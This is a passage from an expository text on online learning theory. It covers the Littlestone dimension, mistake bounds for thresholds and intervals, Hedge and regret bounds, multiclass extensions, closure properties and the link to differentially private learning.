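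Suppose the survivors have dimension d before x arrives. The two groups cannot both have dimension d. If they did, we could place x above a tree of depth d for each group and get a tree of depth d + 1, contradicting the assumption that the survivors have dimension d. So the group with the smaller dimension has dimension at most d − 1, and this group survives when the prediction is wrong. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Correct predictions never raise it, because removing hypotheses cannot create new trees. Once the dimension is 0, all survivors agree on every instance (any disagreement would give a tree of depth 1), and the learner makes no more mistakes.

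The Littlestone dimension therefore equals the best mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee. The upper and lower bounds based on the VC dimension, by contrast, differ by constants and logarithms. The algorithm is mainly useful in proofs, because computing the dimension of the surviving groups is intractable in general, as *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) notes.

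### Between the VC dimension and the logarithm of the class size

For every class H:

VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂|H|

The left inequality holds because any set of k instances that H shatters gives a tree of depth k that H also shatters. The tree has the first instance at the top, the second at every branching point of the next level, and so on. Every path is a labelling of the same k instances, and H contains a hypothesis that fits each labelling. The right inequality holds because any two paths in a tree diverge at some instance, where one has label 0 and the other label 1. No hypothesis can fit both, so a shattered tree of depth d, which has 2^d paths, requires at least 2^d hypotheses.

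The Littlestone dimension can lie at either end of this range. For 1,024 point functions, the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 1, while log₂|H| is 10. For the eight thresholds, the VC dimension is 1, while the Littlestone dimension and log₂|H| are both 3.

The two inequalities together sometimes nearly determine the best mistake bound. Suppose a spam filter checks each message for 1,000 words, and a message is spam exactly when it contains at least one of three particular words, which the learner does not know. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose the three words, so halving makes at most 27 mistakes. Littlestone shows that the VC dimension of this class is at least 24, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 24 mistakes when an adversary chooses the messages.

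Halving would have to track all 166 million candidates. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, stores one weight for each word, starting at 1. It predicts spam if the weights of the words in a message add up to more than 500. When it misses a spam message, it doubles the weights of the words in that message. When it wrongly flags a message, it sets the weights of the words in that message to zero. It makes at most 61 mistakes on this task, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of words.

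A class with finite Littlestone dimension has finite VC dimension, so every online learnable class is also PAC learnable. Littlestone notes that we can also convert an online learner directly into a PAC learner. One method is to run it on random examples and stop when its current hypothesis has labelled many of them correctly in a row. Winnow changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, so in the spam task it uses at most 62 hypotheses. A hypothesis with error above 0.05 labels 139 fresh examples in a row correctly with probability less than 0.05/62. Stopping after such a run therefore gives an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and needs at most 62 × 139 = 8,618 examples.

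### Thresholds on a line

Finite VC dimension does not imply finite Littlestone dimension. The standard counterexample is the class of thresholds on [0,1], which has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

The adversary tracks two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 1. At every stage, all cut points greater than a and at most b fit the answers given so far. The adversary shows the learner the midpoint of a and b, waits for the prediction and announces the opposite label. If it announces 1, the cut point is at or below the midpoint, which becomes the new b. If it announces 0, the cut point is above the midpoint, which becomes the new a. Each round halves the interval, but infinitely many cut points remain. The adversary can therefore contradict the learner in every round, and whenever the game stops, some threshold fits all the answers.

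The corresponding tree has 1/2 at the top, 1/4 and 3/4 below it, then the odd eighths, and so on to any depth. A tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 different instances, and the adversary shows ten of them in each game. The VC dimension is still 1 because it requires all the labellings to occur on one fixed set of instances. Thresholds can label a fixed set of ten points in only eleven ways, but the adversary does not have to choose its ten points in advance.

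Infinite Littlestone dimension has consequences even for independent data. *Differential privacy* requires that changing one person's example hardly affects the learner's output. Sutherland and Hu cite a theorem by Noga Alon and colleagues, published in 2022, that a class is PAC learnable under this requirement exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. So no private learner can PAC learn the thresholds on [0,1], however many examples it has, although they are easy to learn without privacy. Privacy also makes the online game harder. With only three point functions, an ordinary learner makes one mistake, but *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (2026) proves that a private learner's mistakes must grow with the number of rounds T, at least as fast as some power of log T.

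The bisecting adversary needs a new midpoint in every round, and on a finite grid it eventually runs out of them. Each round splits the surviving cut points into two groups, and the adversary does best by making the groups as equal as possible. The dimension of a class of c thresholds is therefore log₂ c, rounded down. An optimal learner makes at most 19 mistakes on a class of a million thresholds and at most 29 on a class of a billion.

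Computers store numbers with finite precision. The usual 64-bit format can represent about 4.6 × 10^18 numbers from 0 to 1, so a threshold learner working with these numbers need never make more than 61 mistakes. The infinite dimension therefore depends on treating the instances as real numbers with unlimited precision. Finite precision helps less with richer classes. For a rule with a million adjustable 64-bit numbers, the same counting argument gives a bound of 64 million mistakes, which is finite but not very useful.

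### The exact cost of an interval

To learn an interval, the learner must find two endpoints instead of one. Until November 2026, the literature gave the mistake bound for intervals only up to a constant factor. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, determined the exact bound for m points in a row, where each rule gives label 1 to a run of consecutive points or to none.

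With 7 points we can check the answer by hand. There are 28 non-empty intervals and one empty one, and 29 is less than 2^5, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 4. Sixteen of the intervals contain the middle point, because the left end can be any of 1 to 4 and the right end any of 4 to 7. Once the adversary has announced label 1 for the middle point, finding each end is a threshold problem with four possibilities. The adversary can force two mistakes on each, four in total, so the dimension is exactly 4.

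A natural way to learn an interval is to predict 0 until the first positive example arrives and then search for each end by bisection. The adversary can force this learner to make 5 mistakes. It presents the middle point first and labels it 1, which causes one mistake, and then forces two more in each search. To guarantee at most 4 mistakes, a learner has to predict 1 for the middle point before it has seen a positive example. If that prediction is wrong, only 13 intervals remain, and the learner can finish with at most three more mistakes.

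The adversary needs a domain of 9 points to force 5 mistakes, 13 points to force 6 and 19 points to force 7. When the domain has m points and m is at least 4, doubling m + 1 adds exactly two mistakes. For unions of up to j intervals, it adds exactly 2j mistakes, one for each endpoint, once m is at least 4j.

Daga and Ramu prove the law by bounding the number of mistakes from below and above. For the lower bound, suppose the adversary has a good plan for some set of points, and we insert a new point into every gap. After the adversary has carried out the old plan, each end of the interval has a new point beside it that could still lie inside or outside, so the adversary can force one more mistake per end. For the upper bound, the learner groups neighbouring points into pairs. It learns the label of whichever point in a pair comes first and copies that label to the other. A copied label is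 wrong only if an end of the interval falls between the two points, which happens at most twice. Daga and Ramu also checked the exact formulas in Lean, a system for computer-verified proofs.

The natural learner makes at most one more mistake than the optimum, and it makes that extra mistake for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000. Daga and Ramu compared it with an optimal learner on intervals drawn uniformly at random, with the points presented in random order, and the natural learner did better.

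| Points | Optimal learner, worst case | Natural learner, worst case | Optimal learner, random average | Natural learner, random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 3.12 | 2.67 |
| 255 | 14 | 15 | 7.07 | 5.36 |
| 4,095 | 22 | 23 | 10.96 | 8.04 |

With 4,095 points, the optimal learner makes one fewer mistake than the natural learner in the worst case but almost three more on average. Someone who expects ordinary data would probably choose the natural learner. The Littlestone dimension gives no reason to choose otherwise, because it measures only the worst case.

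### What the worst case assumes

The adversary for thresholds can choose instances with unlimited precision. After 50 rounds of bisection, the remaining interval is narrower than 10^−15, and the next instance has to fall inside it. Nobody can measure a papaya's softness that precisely, or grow a papaya with a softness specified that precisely.

The adversary also knows the learner's state, so it can work out which instances the learner is still unsure about, and it always asks about one of those. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty of thresholds mainly to this freedom to pick hard examples, possibly in response to the learner's strategy.

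Reacting to the predictions matters less than one might think. Suppose someone draws a cut point uniformly at random before the game and then shows the successive midpoints of a bisection search for it. This sequence takes no account of the learner, yet each new label is a fair coin flip as far as the learner can tell, so it makes T/2 mistakes in expectation over T rounds. The damage comes from instances that close in on the true cut point, chosen by someone who knows where it is. (Showing the learner the whole list of instances in advance would give the secret away.)

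Suppose instances are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and the learner sets its threshold at the smallest positive example so far. It errs on the n-th instance only if that instance is the smallest positive one among the first n. Each of the n instances is equally likely to be the smallest positive one, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/n. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, while the bisecting adversary forces 1,000. According to *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026), the failure of such a simple class against an adversary is a reason to study data between the independent and adversarial extremes.

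In some applications, though, assuming an adversary is reasonable even if nobody is hostile. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that checks a language model's reasoning step by step. If the model uses the checker's verdicts to revise its work, the verdicts influence which steps the checker sees next, so a fixed distribution no longer describes the data well. The paper therefore uses the online game, but counts wrongly accepted steps separately from wrongly rejected ones, and defines a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the best trade-off between the two kinds of mistake.

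Point functions show how large this trade-off can be. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong. A checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject every new step until it has identified the wrong one, so it may reject 999 correct steps. A checker that may accept one wrong step can accept everything until its first mistake, and that mistake identifies the wrong step.

Even a perfect mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary may repeat one instance as often as it likes before presenting a new one. A learner with a bound of 19 may therefore make no mistakes in its first million rounds and still make 19 later.

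The game makes the learner's task too easy in one respect, because it guarantees that some hypothesis in H fits every label. Without that guarantee, a single wrong label can make the Standard Optimal Algorithm permanently discard the right hypothesis. Shalev-Shwartz suggests that this strong assumption may be why online learning researchers paid little attention to Littlestone's theory for twenty years. With noisy labels, the learner has to aim for low regret instead.

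## Regret when no hypothesis in the class is perfect

To keep its regret low in the agnostic game, the learner needs a method that tolerates errors. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) points out that Halving is too brittle for this. The learner also has to randomize its predictions.

### Why the learner has to randomise

An adversary can force any deterministic learner to have regret of at least T/2 over T rounds, even when the class has only two hypotheses, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. The adversary works out the learner's next prediction and announces the opposite label, so the learner makes T mistakes. In each round one of the two hypotheses is right, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues credit this 1965 observation to the information theorist Thomas Cover. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, so in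 the realizable game a learner can guarantee at most one mistake.

The agnostic game therefore lets the learner choose a probability of predicting 1. The adversary may know this probability but has to fix the label before the learner makes the random draw. If the learner flips a fair coin in every round, the adversary can announce 1 every time. The learner then makes T/2 mistakes in expectation, while the hypothesis that always predicts 1 makes none. So the learner has to adjust its probabilities to the labels it has seen.

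### Weighted majority and Hedge

In 1994 Littlestone and Warmuth published the *weighted majority* algorithm, which lowers a hypothesis's influence after a mistake instead of removing it. Each of the N hypotheses, or *experts*, starts with weight 1. In the simplest version, the learner predicts the label with more total weight and then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. When the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was on wrong experts, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best expert makes M mistakes, its final weight is 1/2^M, and the total must be at least that large. The learner therefore makes at most 2.41 × (M + log₂N) mistakes. A milder penalty brings the factor 2.41 close to 2, but Cover's argument shows that no deterministic learner can get below 2 in general.

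The randomised version, often called *Hedge*, removes this factor. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner adds up the weights of the experts that predict 1, divides by the total weight, and predicts 1 with that probability.
2. The adversary reveals the label.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

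If the learner's chance of a mistake in some round is q, then a share q of the weight is on wrong experts. The total weight is therefore multiplied by 1 − q(1 − e^(−η)), which is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). Let L be the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds. The total weight starts at N and ends at no more than N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It must still be at least e^(−ηM), the weight of the best expert. Taking logarithms gives:

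L − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √(½ T ln N).

For Cover's two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 59, while a deterministic learner can have a regret of 5,000. The bound rises to 186 with 1,000 hypotheses and 263 with a million. For 1,000 hypotheses, η is about 0.074, so one wrong label reduces the best hypothesis's weight by only 7 per cent. A hypothesis that has made 100 more mistakes than another has about 1/1,700 of the other's weight.

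This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. If the learner doesn't know T, it can run Hedge for one round and then restart it repeatedly, doubling the number of rounds each time, which multiplies the bound by at most 3.4. The learner can also do better when the best hypothesis is good. Ben-David and colleagues give a bound of M + √(2M ln N) + ln N expected mistakes if the learner knows that some expert makes at most M. With 1,000 experts and M = 100, this is about 144, while the deterministic version that halves weights is only guaranteed to make at most 264.

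### Replacing an infinite class with finitely many experts

Hedge cannot give each hypothesis its own weight if the class is infinite, because ln N would be infinite too. Ben-David and colleagues solved this in 2009 for classes of finite Littlestone dimension d. They used the fact that an expert can be any procedure that makes a prediction from the instances seen so far, not just a fixed hypothesis.

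Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm with a list of at most d rounds. In the listed rounds it predicts the opposite of the algorithm's prediction, and in all other rounds it follows the algorithm. After each round, it keeps only the hypotheses that agree with its own prediction, and it never uses the announced labels.

For every hypothesis h and every sequence of instances, one of these experts makes the same predictions as h. If the Standard Optimal Algorithm runs on these instances with the labels that h gives them, it makes at most d mistakes, because the labels are realizable. The expert whose list contains exactly the rounds with those mistakes corrects them all, so its predictions match h in every round.

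Point functions have dimension 1 even when the domain is infinite. For this class, the algorithm predicts 0 until it receives an instance with label 1. One expert has an empty list and always predicts 0. The expert with round 7 on its list predicts 0 in the first six rounds, predicts 1 in round 7, and from then on gives label 1 only to the instance from that round. For 10,000 rounds, 10,001 experts can replace infinitely many hypotheses.

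In general, the number of experts is the number of ways to choose at most d of the T rounds. This is the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and it is at most (eT/d)^d. Hedge over these experts therefore has:

regret ≤ √(½ dT ln(eT/d))

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below √(dT/8). The adversary takes a mistake tree of depth d that the class shatters and divides the game into d blocks of T/d rounds. In every round of the first block, it shows the instance at the root and labels it by a fair coin flip. It then follows the branch for the more frequent label and repeats the process with the next instance in the next block, until it reaches the bottom of the tree. Every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. Some hypothesis gives the more frequent label in every block, so it makes fewer mistakes on average. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, each block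 has 1,000 rounds, and the more frequent label appears at least 511 times on average. Over all ten blocks, the bound gives a regret of at least 111.

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for thresholds on [0,1], the adversary can walk down a mistake tree for all T rounds, choosing each label by a coin flip. The learner then makes T/2 mistakes in expectation while some hypothesis makes none, so the expected regret is T/2. A class therefore has a learner with sublinear regret exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also the condition for a finite mistake bound in the realizable game.

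Regret must grow with √T for any class with at least two different hypotheses. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this to rules that generate a chain of symbols one at a time. For these rules, regret can grow more slowly than √T only if the generation process reduces the whole class to a single function.

The lower bound depends on giving the same instance contradictory labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) considers the case where each instance always has the same label, though no hypothesis has to fit all the labels. Suppose any two hypotheses in the class differ on at most K instances. The learner can memorise the labels it has seen and follow one fixed hypothesis on new instances. It makes at most one more mistake than the best hypothesis for each instance on which the fixed hypothesis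 and the best one differ, so its regret is at most K. For point functions K is 2, whereas with arbitrary labels the regret for the same class is at least 35 after 10,000 rounds.

Random noise is also easier to handle than labels chosen by an adversary. Suppose some hypothesis is correct, but each label the learner sees is wrong with probability at most 1/4, independently of the others. Ben-David and colleagues count how often the learner's prediction differs from the correct label, not the noisy one. With 1,000 hypotheses and a larger learning rate, Hedge makes at most 52 such mistakes in expectation, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, up to 2,500 of the labels it sees may be wrong. For infinite classes the bound grows with d ln T, and for some of them no learner can avoid logarithmic growth in T.

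### Removing the logarithm

The upper and lower bounds on regret for arbitrary labels differed by a factor of about √(log T). Ben-David and colleagues named this gap as their main open question. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues closed it twelve years later in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021), proving that the optimal regret is of order √(dT).

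The logarithm comes from requiring an expert that copies each hypothesis perfectly. A learner whose regret will be in the hundreds anyway loses little if its expert differs from the best hypothesis in a few dozen rounds, so Alon and colleagues looked for approximate copies. They used a *fractional cover*, which is a probability distribution over experts, because they could not show that there is a small list of experts with a close match for every hypothesis. For every hypothesis and every sequence, an expert drawn from this distribution has probability at least (ε/C)^d of agreeing with the hypothesis in all but a fraction ε of the rounds, where C is a constant. This lower bound does not depend on T.

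One can build the distribution by drawing about d/ε rounds at random and constructing the earlier kind of experts for those rounds only. An expert that updates only in these rounds can still match a hypothesis in almost every round, because if the two disagreed often, one of the chosen rounds would probably have exposed it.

The proof also uses *chaining*, which Michel Talagrand had used in 1994 to remove a similar logarithmic factor for independent data. It approximates each hypothesis by a series of experts, each closer than the last. Close approximations require many experts, but consecutive experts in the series differ in few rounds, so their scores can differ only slightly by chance. These differences add up to order √(dT).

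The table shows the bounds for a class of dimension 10. The middle column leaves out the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify.

| Rounds | No learner can guarantee less than | √(dT) | Hedge with the 2009 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 100 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 112 | 316 | 629 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,118 | 3,162 | 7,910 |

When d is about 10, √(dT) is about 3 per cent of the rounds for 10,000 rounds and about 0.3 per cent for a million. The learner needs on the order of d/ε² rounds to bring the regret per round down to ε. The agnostic batch problem has the same rate, with the VC dimension in place of d.

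Alon and colleagues reached this result through a question about sampling. Suppose a program keeps a random sample of a long stream of items, while an adversary watches which items it keeps and chooses the next item accordingly. The goal is for every set in some class to have nearly the same frequency in the sample as in the stream. A sample size that works for streams of any length exists exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds fail because the adversary can bisect as before, placing the cut above each item the program keeps and at or below each item it discards. Every item in the sample is then below the final cut, even if most of the stream is not. The existence of such a sample size is the adversarial counterpart of uniform convergence, and for two labels it is equivalent to online learnability.

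### More than two labels

Many tasks have far more than two possible answers, such as naming the person in a photograph. The Littlestone dimension extends to these tasks if the two branches at each branching point of a mistake tree may carry any two different labels. Daniely, Sabato, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2011 that this dimension again gives the best mistake bound in the realizable game. Their agnostic bound grew with the number of labels, so it gave no guarantee when that number was infinite.

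With two labels, an expert that rejects the recommended label has only one alternative. With infinitely many labels, the list would also have to specify which label to predict, so there would be infinitely many experts. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2023) solves this by using each expert's list of at most d rounds to specify when it learns. The expert always predicts the label that the Standard Optimal Algorithm recommends, but it updates its set of hypotheses only in the listed rounds, using the label that the adversary announces.

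One of these experts is good enough. The rounds in which the best hypothesis is right form a realizable game, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes on them if it updates only after a mistake. The expert whose list contains exactly those mistakes is therefore wrong at most d more times than the best hypothesis. The number of experts is still at most (eT/d)^d, whatever the number of labels. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the regret bound rises only from 629 to 639.

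With infinitely many labels, however, a class can be learnable without having uniform convergence. Hanneke and colleagues use an example from earlier work on independent data. For each set A of instances, the class contains a rule that labels every member of A "A" and everything else "blank". A learner can predict "blank" until it sees a label that names a set, which reveals the whole rule. It makes at most one mistake in the realizable game, and the Littlestone dimension is 1. But suppose the correct label is always "blank", and take any finite sample. The rule for the set of all instances outside the sample makes no errors on the sample and is wrong everywhere else. ERM could return this rule, so a low training error is no evidence of a low true error in this class. With finitely many labels, online learnability and uniform convergence remain equivalent.

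The bound of Hanneke and colleagues still contained a logarithm. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, October 2026) removed it by proving that the optimal regret is of order √(dT) for any number of labels. Ashkezari and Ben-David asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to combine their own notion of a cover with the fractional covers of 2021. The model found the proof, which they then checked and rewrote.

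The main obstacle was that an expert may be right in many rounds in which the hypothesis it approximates is wrong. This improves the expert's score, but two experts that approximate the same hypothesis can then disagree in many rounds, and chaining works only if their predictions are close. The proof analyses an equivalent game in which the adversary commits to a probability for each label before the learner responds. The learner can then follow the expert most likely to be right. Only hypotheses that outperform this learner contribute to the regret, and an expert can outperform it only by luck. An expert that approximates such a hypothesis therefore cannot be right in many rounds in which the hypothesis is wrong. The argument also removes a technical condition on the class that the 2021 theorem required for two labels.

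Randomisation helps more when several answers can be correct. With a single correct label, it avoids at most half of the mistakes in the realizable game. *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) shows that if the adversary reveals a set of acceptable labels, a randomised learner may succeed where every deterministic one fails. Suppose the learner must name a whole number, and the adversary excludes one number in each round. For each number, the class contains a rule that always names that number. A deterministic learner can be wrong every time, although infinitely many of the rules are never wrong. A learner that draws a number between 1 and a million at random each round expects at most 0.001 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

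The step from the realizable to the agnostic game also works for losses other than the number of mistakes. In *A Unified Theory of Supervised Online Learnability*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2025) carry it out for every bounded loss, including the distance between a predicted number and the true one. They define a dimension that determines learnability for each of these losses and equals the Littlestone dimension when the loss is the number of mistakes.

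### Low regret and poor predictions

A regret bound compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class, which may be poor. Suppose papayas are tasty only in the middle half of the softness range, and softness is spread evenly over 1,000 possible values. The best threshold is wrong about a quarter of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge over about 1,000 thresholds has a regret of at most 186, so the guarantee allows about 2,686 mistakes. Replacing the thresholds with the 500,501 intervals on the same values, counting the empty one, raises the regret bound to 256. But the best interval makes no mistakes, so the guarantee allows only about 256 mistakes, and the larger class is the better choice here.

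The comparison also uses only the instances and labels that occurred. Hedge's bound holds even if the adversary reacts to the learner's earlier predictions, but the regret then has a narrower meaning. For example, spammers might rewrite their messages to get past the current filter. Regret compares that filter's mistakes with the mistakes another filter would have made on the same messages. If the other filter had been in use from the start, the spammers would have written different messages, so it might have made far fewer mistakes even when the measured regret is low.

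## Why finite dimension became the standard assumption

Learning theorists often assume, without giving a reason, that H has finite VC dimension or, for online problems, finite Littlestone dimension. The main reason is that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Any condition on H that guarantees PAC learnability also implies finite VC dimension, so a more permissive condition cannot admit any new classes. The same holds for mistake bounds and Littlestone dimension. Learning a class of infinite dimension therefore requires changing something other than the condition on H, for example by asking for a guarantee that covers only some distributions.

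The dimension d also determines the number of examples needed (d/ε or d/ε², up to constants), the number of mistakes (d) and the regret (√(dT)). Bounding the dimension of a new class therefore bounds all three.

When the labels are 0 and 1, the same dimension determines whether a class is learnable in both the realizable and agnostic cases. Anderson and Benedikt (2026), in *From learnable objects to learnable random objects*, recall that when hypotheses predict numbers between 0 and 1, some classes are learnable in the realizable case but not in the agnostic case, and each case has its own dimension.

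### Building classes from simpler ones

Combining classes of finite VC dimension often produces another class of finite VC dimension. Suppose a papaya is tasty when its colour and softness lie in three half-planes at once. Richard Dudley showed in 1978 that such combinations have finite VC dimension, using the Sauer–Shelah lemma. On 41 instances, half-planes produce at most 11,522 labellings, so three of them together produce at most 11,522³, or about 1.5 × 10^12. This is fewer than the 2.2 × 10^12 possible labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 40. It is actually 7, because some labelling of any eight points is impossible. If the points are the corners of a convex polygon, alternating labels would require four half-planes. Otherwise, one point lies within the region spanned by the others, and half-planes that contain the others must contain it too. In general, combining k classes of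 dimension d by a fixed rule gives a dimension of order kd log k at most.

*Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Alon, Beimel and colleagues, 2020) proved that the Littlestone dimension also stays finite when k classes of finite Littlestone dimension are combined by a fixed Boolean rule, but its general bound grew exponentially with k. *Near-tight closure bounds for Littlestone and threshold dimensions* (2020) removed the exponential dependence and showed that the new bound is tight up to a factor of log k.

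A bound of this kind has a short proof using the experts from the agnostic game. Over n rounds, at most (en/d)^d experts can copy every hypothesis in a class of dimension d. Choosing one expert from each of the k classes and combining their predictions by the rule gives at most (en/d)^(kd) combined experts, one of which copies the correct combination. Halving over these experts makes at most kd log₂(en/d) mistakes. If the combined class has Littlestone dimension n, an adversary can force n mistakes in n rounds, so n is at most kd log₂(en/d).

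The number of intervals, k, has to be fixed in advance. Unions of three intervals have finite VC dimension, but if the number is unlimited, unions of intervals can label any finite set of points in every possible way.

Exchanging instances and hypotheses gives the dual class, which is used in sample compression. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that a class of VC dimension d has a dual of dimension at most 2^(d+1) − 1. For the Littlestone dimension, the known bound was doubly exponential until November 2026, when *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) reduced it to a single exponential, (3/2) × 9^d. The paper's first version had d² in the exponent. Yuval Filmus gave that version to ChatGPT, which found the proof of the sharper bound. The base 9 might be lowered, but the bound must stay exponential, because the class of all labellings of 2^d points has Littlestone dimension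 2^d and its dual has dimension d.

Anderson and Benedikt study averages. Suppose each query to a database returns the fraction of records inside some rectangle, and a learner must predict the answers to new queries from a few answered ones. The unknown is now a probability distribution over records, and the predictions are fractions. Anderson and Benedikt prove that if the original class is agnostically learnable, so is the class of averages, both from independent examples and online. For independent examples, they measure how well the functions in a class can match random signs, +1 or −1, attached to the instances. Averaging cannot improve the best match, because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima.

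Their result also improves the rate. For rectangles, an earlier bound by Hu and colleagues required about 1/ε⁵ examples, while the new bound grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of examples by about 4 instead of 32. Realizable learnability is less robust, since Anderson and Benedikt give classes that are learnable in the realizable case even though a class of averages built from them is not.

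Finite Littlestone dimension also limits mistakes in a newer problem, learning step-by-step reasoning. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel consider a rule that reads a string of 0s and 1s, appends one symbol, and repeats this on the longer string for M steps in total. The last symbol is the answer. If the class of rules has Littlestone dimension d and the learner sees the whole chain after each round, it makes at most d mistakes, however large M is. The proof adapts the Standard Optimal Algorithm. In each round, at most one possible chain would leave the dimension of the rules consistent with the chains seen so far unchanged. The learner predicts that chain, so every mistake lowers the dimension. If the learner sees only the final answer, the bound becomes order d log(dM), and for some classes the number of mistakes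 must grow as d log M.

Doron-Arad and colleagues restrict these results to finite Littlestone dimension and defend the choice with a counterexample, a class of infinite dimension. For M of 5 or more, the task is trivial for this class when M is odd but impossible when M is even, even if the learner sees every step. So without the assumption, no general law can describe how difficulty grows with M. However, the class was built to be a counterexample, and a class of infinite dimension that someone wants to learn in practice may behave much better.

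### Learning without revealing anyone's data

Finite Littlestone dimension, as mentioned earlier, is also the condition for PAC learning under differential privacy. The precise definition of privacy uses two small numbers, λ and τ (usually written ε and δ). Take any two samples that differ in one example, and any set E of possible outputs. The learner is private if

probability of E on one sample ≤ e^λ × (probability of E on the other sample) + τ

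With λ = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5 per cent, plus τ. For a sample of m people, τ must be much smaller than 1/m, because a program that publishes one random record in full satisfies the definition with τ = 1/m. Privacy is *pure* if τ = 0 and *approximate* if τ may be positive. The equivalence with finite Littlestone dimension holds for approximate privacy but not for pure privacy, under which even some classes of Littlestone dimension 2 are not learnable.

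Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that a privately learnable class must have finite Littlestone dimension. They reduced the problem to learning thresholds. By a theorem of Shelah, a class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long threshold patterns, meaning instances x₁, …, x_k and hypotheses h₁, …, h_k such that h_i labels x_j as 1 exactly when i ≤ j. They therefore only had to show that the number of examples a private learner needs to learn thresholds grows without bound as the number of possible cut points increases.

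Ramsey's theorem is, roughly, that every large enough structure contains a large orderly part. Here it gives a large set of instances on which the learner's probability of answering 1 depends almost entirely on how many sample points lie at or below the instance. Suppose half of the m examples in the sample have label 0 and half have label 1. An accurate learner rarely answers 1 near the bottom and usually does near the top, so at some example the probability jumps by at least order 1/m. If we move that example within a wide gap between its neighbours, the jump moves too, so the output reveals something about where one person's example lies.

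Privacy requires the outputs for all these positions to be almost indistinguishable. Alon, Livni and colleagues show that this limits the number of positions to about 2^(m²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. Because the Ramsey step shrinks the domain so much, the resulting lower bound on m is only of order log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. This is 4 for n = 65,536 and 5 for n = 2^65,536. But log* n grows without limit, so no sample size works for an infinite set of thresholds.

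*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2021) proved the converse. The proof uses a learner that often returns exactly the same hypothesis on fresh samples. We can run this learner on many separate samples, count how often each hypothesis appears, add some noise to the counts, and publish only the hypotheses with high counts. One person's record affects only one run, so it hardly changes the result. A private test on new data then picks a good hypothesis from this short list.

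Point functions show why a small Littlestone dimension helps. The Standard Optimal Algorithm returns "always 0" if the sample contains no instance labeled 1, and the correct rule otherwise, so one of these two outputs must appear in at least half of the runs. A threshold learner, by contrast, may return a different cut point on every run.

For larger d, Bun and colleagues force the algorithm to make more mistakes, because it has found the correct rule once it has made d of them. If two samples lead to different hypotheses, the procedure picks an instance on which they disagree, guesses its label by a coin flip, and adds this example to the sample whose hypothesis got it wrong, which causes one more mistake. If all the guesses are right, the algorithm reaches the correct rule. This may take up to about 2^d guesses, so the chance of success is tiny and the number of examples is doubly exponential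 in d.

Later work reduced this number to about d⁶ in 2021 and then to about d⁵ (Lyu, 2025, *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*). In October 2026, Moran and Yan (2026) reduced it to order d log d in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*. Several researchers had conjectured that classes of small VC dimension need far fewer examples, with the number growing only as a power of log* d. A month after Moran and Yan's paper, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* by constructing classes of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension d that need order d log d examples. Moran and Yan's bound is therefore tight for these classes.

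In Stemmer and Tsfadia's construction, each example names one set from a hidden chain of nested sets. Without privacy, the learner can find a member of the largest set from a single example. A private learner must not depend on so few examples, and Stemmer and Tsfadia prove that an accurate predictor for their class would make it easy to find such a member. Thresholds of the same Littlestone dimension need only a power of log* d examples. Finite Littlestone dimension therefore determines whether a class can be learned privately, but classes with the same dimension can need very different numbers of examples.

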